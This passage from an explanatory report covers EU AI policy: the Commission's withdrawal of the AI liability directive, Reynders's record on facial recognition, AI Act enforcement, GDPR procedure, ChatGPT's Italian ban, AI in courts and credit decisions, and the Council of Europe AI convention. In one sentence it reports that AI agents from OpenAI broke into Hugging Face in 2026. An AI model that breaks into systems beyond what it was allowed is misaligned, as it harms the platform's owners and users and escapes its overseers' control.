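On the same day, US Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation of AI at a summit in Paris. Datta and Hartmann (2025) linked the two events in their headline, *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*. Virkkunen denied that the US had applied pressure. According to Dataconomy, she told the Financial Times that the aim was to make Europe more competitive by cutting red tape and to spare companies extra reporting obligations. However, the AILD would not have required companies to report regularly.

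The timing is poor evidence that Vance caused the withdrawal, because the talks had hardly moved in more than two years. ITPro, in *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*, also doubted that the decision was a reaction to his speech. Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat, asked the Commission for its documents on the withdrawal and received no answer. In July 2025 he said he would sue for them, and he filed a case at the EU's General Court (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*).

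Voss blamed industry lobbying. He called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" that would bring a "Wild West approach" to liability (Kroet, *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*). Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the programme, replied that the proposals listed for withdrawal had been stuck, sometimes for years, and that he doubted they would progress in 2025. He said Parliament and the Council could still persuade the Commission to keep them. CCIA Europe called the withdrawal "a positive and welcome development" (Coulter, 2025, *EU scraps proposed AI rules in wake of Paris summit*).

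Šefčovič's forecast was reasonable, since Parliament did not plan to vote on the proposal until 2026. It was also partly self-fulfilling, because neither Parliament nor the Council had yet adopted a negotiating position.

BEUC, Mozilla, the free-expression group Article 19 and others sent their open letter on 7 April to Virkkunen and to Michael McGrath, who had taken over Reynders's justice and consumer portfolio. Two days later Virkkunen told the Legal Affairs Committee that the EU had to implement the AI Act fully before proposing new rules. Voss replied that a digital single market needed liability rules anyway. He and the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei then asked the Commission to update the directive as part of its planned simplification of digital law, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*.

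Voss did not have the support of his own political group. Christian Democrats on the Internal Market Committee backed rejection, as did members of Renew Europe, which includes Reynders's party. In May that committee urged the Legal Affairs Committee to reject the proposal.

The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, eight days before Parliament published Bertolini's study, and made it official on 6 October, according to the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* reports that the committee rejected a proposal to challenge the decision in court on 3 December.

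### Rogue agents and a new debate in 2026

Fault-based claims over AI now depend on national law, as Baker McKenzie confirmed in January 2026. Parliament returned to the subject after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. In a debate on 22 October, Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." She wanted the law to cover AI testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

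The Commission defended the withdrawal and offered no replacement. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner who spoke for it, blamed "a big reluctance by the Council", Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. He said the AI Act and the revised PLD covered certain aspects of liability, a more modest claim than Kokalari's. Virkkunen had said earlier that month that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the Act since August 2026, but Benifei pointed out that a fine does not compensate the victim.

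The revised PLD would do little to help a European company that suffered a break-in like Hugging Face's, because it compensates only individuals and covers products on the market or in service, not a model under test. The AILD would have allowed the company to claim, but its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, which a general-purpose model under test would not normally be. Reviving the 2022 text unchanged would therefore leave much of this problem unsolved. The 2024 study's proposal to include general-purpose AI comes closer to solving it.

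Renew Europe has since taken up a different kind of harm, holding a seminar on chatbots and children in November 2026, announced as *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026).

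## Reynders on the AI Act, data protection, courts and consumers

Reynders had a smaller part in the AI Act than in the liability proposals. Breton's department drafted the Act, and Breton presented it on 21 April 2021 with Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy. Apart from liability, Reynders spoke about AI mostly in relation to his own portfolio.

### Facial recognition

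Campaigners nevertheless thought he could influence the draft. In EDRi's *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines in the upcoming* (2021), digital rights groups asked him and five other commissioners to prohibit uses of AI that violate fundamental rights. On 1 April 2021, a group of 52 organisations addressed another letter to Reynders alone, copying in his colleagues. In the letter, published in Statewatch's *To protect fundamental rights, a ban on biometric mass surveillance is needed* (2021), they asked for a ban on facial recognition and similar techniques that scan people indiscriminately in public places.

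EU privacy law already restricted such scanning, so the groups had to explain why a further ban was necessary. They argued that companies were evading the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by claiming that people had consented, and that police forces were interpreting an exception for strictly necessary uses too broadly. Denmark had passed a law that allowed facial recognition at football matches. In Italy, campaigners had forced the city of Como to shut down its system, but Turin then introduced the same thing, which helps explain why the groups were tired of fighting the practice city by city. These cases don't establish how common it was.

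Reynders does not appear to have answered the letter in public. The Commission's proposal three weeks later only partly met the request. It classed all remote biometric identification, in which a system screens many people at a distance, as high-risk. It banned the police from using such systems in real time in public places, with three exceptions: finding victims such as missing children, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and tracking down people suspected of serious crimes.

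On 16 July 2021 Reynders told the EU's justice ministers in Ljubljana that the Commission's main objective was to protect fundamental rights where AI and justice meet, according to Agence Europe's *Commission reminds Member States of its priorities in use of artificial intelligence*. The same report, without quoting Reynders on this point, gives the Commission's position that biometric identification endangers fundamental rights but that exceptions may be justified to rescue victims or prevent terrorism.

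That account omits the exception for suspects, which worried critics most. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, argued that it would justify permanent face surveillance everywhere, because the police are looking for thousands of suspects at any time. The proposal did require limits on time and place, and a judge or an independent authority had to approve each use, normally in advance. How far Breyer's fear was justified therefore depended on how readily they approved requests.

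Privacy regulators also wanted a stricter law. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, jointly called for a general ban on the automated recognition of people in public spaces.

Bits of Freedom's *The European Commission does not sufficiently understand the need for a better* (2022) criticises a reply to the Dutch Senate in which the Commission defended the narrower ban. The Dutch campaign group pointed out that the police could still record everyone and run the software later. They could then reconstruct where a person had been, and with whom, over months or years, which could expose whistleblowers and journalists' sources. The Commission had also mentioned benefits of biometric technology, such as recognising emotions for blind people and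 warning drivers who are falling asleep. Bits of Freedom objected that there was no sound scientific basis for reading emotions from faces. This objection is much weaker against the driver warning, since drowsiness is a physical state. The Commission answered the Senate collectively, so its reply is not evidence of what Reynders himself thought.

Criticism also came from his own political family. In *AI Act*, Karen Melchior, who negotiated on the Act for Renew Europe in the Legal Affairs Committee, calls the Commission's original ban "riddled with loopholes". The final text keeps all three exceptions but lists the crimes for which the police may search for suspects. It generally requires authorisation to search recorded footage for a suspect, and it bans emotion recognition at work and in schools except for medical or safety reasons. These bans have applied since February 2025.

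### Who enforces the AI Act, and when

The AI Act leaves most enforcement to authorities that each member state chooses, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Reynders spoke about enforcement ten days before he left office, in the speech published as *IAPP Europe Data Protection Congress 2024*. He said that privacy was becoming less isolated, and that privacy regulators would have to cooperate with other regulators and interpret data protection rules consistently alongside the EU's newer digital laws. He did not say which authorities should be in charge of AI.

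The European Data Protection Supervisor (2026) told members of Parliament that the European Data Protection Board has no role in enforcing the AI Act itself, but that data protection authorities still regulate the many AI systems that process personal data. The haulage company that rejected the dispatcher could therefore answer to one authority for how it oversees its recruitment software and to another for how it handles her data.

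Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their regulators. Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* reports that 31 organisations complained about the delay and pointed to Hungary, which had passed a law allowing facial recognition at Pride events. Legal experts considered this use illegal under the AI Act. The Hungarian law bears out the fears of the groups that wrote to Reynders in 2021, but even the ban without exceptions that they demanded would need an authority willing to enforce it.

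An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 also postponed the Act's strictest duties. For uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and certain work in courts, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The AILD would have treated a breach of these duties as fault.

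The privacy regulators had supported simpler rules but warned in January 2026 that simplification must not lower the protection of fundamental rights, according to IDPC's *EDPB and EDPS support streamlining AI Act implementation but call for stronger*. They objected in particular to a plan to abolish registration for systems that fall into a high-risk category but that their providers consider exempt. According to the European Data Protection Board's *114th Plenary meeting*, the plan would give providers an incentive to claim undeserved exemptions to avoid public scrutiny. The regulators also wanted data protection authorities to help supervise sandboxes, the controlled settings in which companies test new AI systems.

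Other parts of the Act have gone ahead. CEPA reports that rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in the summer of 2026. Reynders had raised a related problem in his 2024 speech, saying that manipulative methods, sometimes using AI, had spread before that year's European elections. He credited the lack of major disruption to years of work on protecting democracy. That may be right, but he offered no evidence to rule out other causes.

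### Data protection and slow enforcement

Under the GDPR, each member state has its own data protection authority, and a "one-stop shop" rule determines which one leads a cross-border case. If a company has its main EU office in Dublin, the Irish authority investigates, even when the complaint comes from Vienna or Madrid. It then sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute.

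This spares companies 27 parallel investigations, but it can create a bottleneck because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was not monitoring Ireland's enforcement properly. In early 2023, the Commission agreed to ask for regular updates on large cases. The 52 groups that wrote to Reynders about facial recognition had similarly complained that weak enforcement left individuals and charities to fight unlawful surveillance by filing complaints and lawsuits.

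On 4 July 2023 the Commission proposed a regulation to speed up cross-border GDPR cases. It kept the one-stop shop and concentrated on procedure. National authorities had different rules on what a complaint must contain, how far complainants could take part and when a company could see the file. In his 2024 speech, Reynders said the authorities had asked for common rules. He promised faster decisions, quicker remedies for individuals and more legal certainty for businesses, and he stressed that the proposal did not change the GDPR's fundamental principles.

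He had opened the final negotiations with Parliament and the Council two weeks before that speech. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech member of Parliament, said the aim was a "coherent and effective framework" that would improve access to justice (IAPP, 2024). The institutions adopted the regulation in November 2025, a year after Reynders left, and it will apply from April 2027. Authorities will normally have 15 months to investigate a case, and up to 12 more if it is complex.

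A deadline addresses the complaint about delay more directly than common forms and hearing rights do, but this one is still long for AI. A complex investigation may take 27 months, longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and the end of Reynders's term.

### ChatGPT and the training of AI models

*Italy bans ChatGPT until OpenAI makes the hit A.I. respect Europe’s privacy* (Meyer, 2023) reports that the Italian data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. The authority accused OpenAI of several GDPR violations, including that ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about people.

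OpenAI had no office in the EU, so the one-stop shop did not apply. The Italians therefore did not have to wait for Ireland, and every other authority could have opened its own case and reached a different conclusion. Germany's data protection commissioner said his country could follow Italy, and Spain's authority announced a preliminary investigation. On 13 April the European Data Protection Board set up a task force, which Reuters' *European privacy watchdog creates ChatGPT task force* (2023) describes as a possible first step towards a common policy.

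OpenAI restored its service in Italy after making changes. According to Clyde & Co's *ChatGPT faces further investigation from the EU and Beyond* (2023), it began asking new users for their date of birth, blocked children under 13 and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that their parents had agreed. This was a modest safeguard, since a child can enter a false date, and it didn't address false information in ChatGPT's answers.

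According to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*, OpenAI opened an Irish office in February 2024, and Ireland was then expected to take the lead. The task force published preliminary findings that spring and still saw several problems with how OpenAI handled personal data.

Reynders appears to have said little in public about the Italian order. The authorities are independent, so the Commission could not have told them what to decide. In November 2024 he cited AI model training as one example of why companies need to deal with privacy earlier and consider a wider range of situations. He left open the main legal question of whether a company may train a model on personal data collected from the internet without asking anyone.

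The European Data Protection Board addressed that question less than three weeks after he left office. It concluded that a company can sometimes rely on its "legitimate interests" instead of consent, but must show that it needs the data and that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its interest. The Board added that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so the GDPR may still apply to the finished model.

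In November 2025, separately from the AI Act amendment, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to specify that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. The proposal would keep the balancing test but make it harder to argue that AI training has no legal basis. It would also change what companies may do with people's data, while Reynders's reform had changed only the procedure for enforcing the GDPR.

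### What judges may leave to AI

Reynders's most direct statement on the limits of AI was about courts. "AI cannot be used for everything," he said after the Ljubljana meeting in July 2021. According to Agence Europe, he added that judges and prosecutors had to understand how the technology works and remain transparent and accountable. A few weeks earlier, Parliament's Civil Liberties Committee had called for more human control of AI in the justice system.

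He did not list the tasks that AI should never do. The Commission had gone into more detail in its digital justice plan of 2 December 2020. It saw AI as useful for removing names from judgments before publication, transcribing hearings and translating documents. It was much more cautious about software that predicts or recommends the outcome of a case, because such software can reproduce bias in old decisions and its reasoning may be impossible to follow.

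The AI Act makes roughly the same distinction. It treats a system as high-risk if it helps a judge research the facts and the law or apply the law to the facts, but normally not if it only removes names or schedules hearings. The Act's recitals state that AI may support judges but must not replace them, and that a human must still make the final decision.

Reynders's remark about understanding the technology concerns the weak point of this rule. Suppose a judge must decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and a program rates him as likely to reoffend. The judge signs the order, so a human has made the final decision. But if she can't tell that the program gave great weight to his postcode, she has no sound basis for disagreeing with it. The recruiter who follows nearly every score has the same problem, though the defendant has much more to lose than a job applicant.

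When the EU's justice ministers discussed the subject again in Budapest three years later, the head of the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights made a similar point. Rautio (2024), in *Addressing justice ministers at EU Justice Home Affairs Council meeting*, said that AI offered great potential in the justice sector but also raised real concerns about digital justice.

The main law to come out of the 2020 plan is the regulation on digital judicial cooperation, which the EU adopted in December 2023. It requires courts in different member states to exchange documents through a secure computer system, and it lets people file certain cross-border claims online and attend hearings by video. It has little to do with AI, and the rules for judges who use AI in those cases are in the AI Act.

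### Consumers and automated credit decisions

Reynders's consumer programme, the New Consumer Agenda of 13 November 2020, anticipated the liability proposals. In it, the Commission promised an AI law with a high level of consumer protection, and equal protection for people harmed by AI, a promise it repeated at the 2022 launch. The Commission also used the agenda to announce new laws on product safety and consumer credit.

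The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 created a right that the borrowers discussed earlier could use when a lender relies on automated processing of personal data to assess whether they can repay a loan. They can ask for a person to step in, explain the assessment and its logic, listen to their side and review the decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the borrower that it used automated processing. It may not base the assessment on data from social networks or on sensitive data such as health records.

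Suppose a bank refuses a woman a car loan because its software treats a gap in her earnings as a risk. The gap was parental leave. Under the directive, she can find out that the gap counted against her, explain it and have someone look at the application again.

The right covers more cases than the GDPR's older rule, which applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. The credit directive applies even if an employee made the final decision, as long as automated processing was part of the assessment. The AILD would have excluded many such cases. But the credit directive doesn't entitle the woman to the loan or to compensation, and the reviewer may defer to the software again.

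Member states had to apply the new rules from 20 November 2026, so it is too early to know whether reviews change many decisions. Reynders's department prepared the directive, but Parliament and the Council settled its final wording. The directive is better evidence of the policy he was responsible for than of his personal opinions.

In November 2024, Reynders said that a growing gap in power and information between businesses and consumers had exposed many vulnerabilities, including those of young people. He expected a future Digital Fairness Act to deal with addictive design, influencers and "dark patterns", which are screens laid out to push people into choices they did not mean to make. He also said that the Commission was considering a stronger role for itself in cases that affect consumers across the EU. In data protection, by contrast, he wanted to keep national authorities in the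 lead.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, whose 46 member states include all 27 EU countries, drew up a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In November 2022 the EU's governments authorised the Commission to negotiate on the EU's behalf. The Commission needed a treaty compatible with the AI Act, which was still going through the European Parliament and the Council of the EU.

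The hardest question was whether the treaty should bind private companies. The final text applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each country must also address the risks from other companies, either by applying the convention's obligations to them or by taking other suitable measures. A police force that buys facial recognition software is therefore covered everywhere, but the rules for a supermarket chain that uses the same software may differ considerably between countries. The choice matters less inside the EU, where the AI Act already binds private companies.

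Reynders was on leave when the negotiations ended with the convention's adoption and when the AI Act received final approval. Reichel (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, dates these events to 17 May and 21 May. Reynders had taken leave from 15 April to 25 June 2024 to campaign for Secretary General of the Council of Europe, the organisation responsible for the convention, and Jourová took over his duties. On 25 June the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly elected Alain Berset with 114 votes, ahead of Indrek Saar of Estonia with 85 and Reynders with 46.

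The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature in Vilnius. Jourová signed for the EU, although Reynders was back in office. In his speech that November, Reynders mentioned the EU's growing international work on AI but not the convention. There is little sign that he shaped the text himself.

The EU has signed the convention, but the Council of the EU must conclude it with Parliament's consent before it can bind the EU. The Commission proposed this step in 2025. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.
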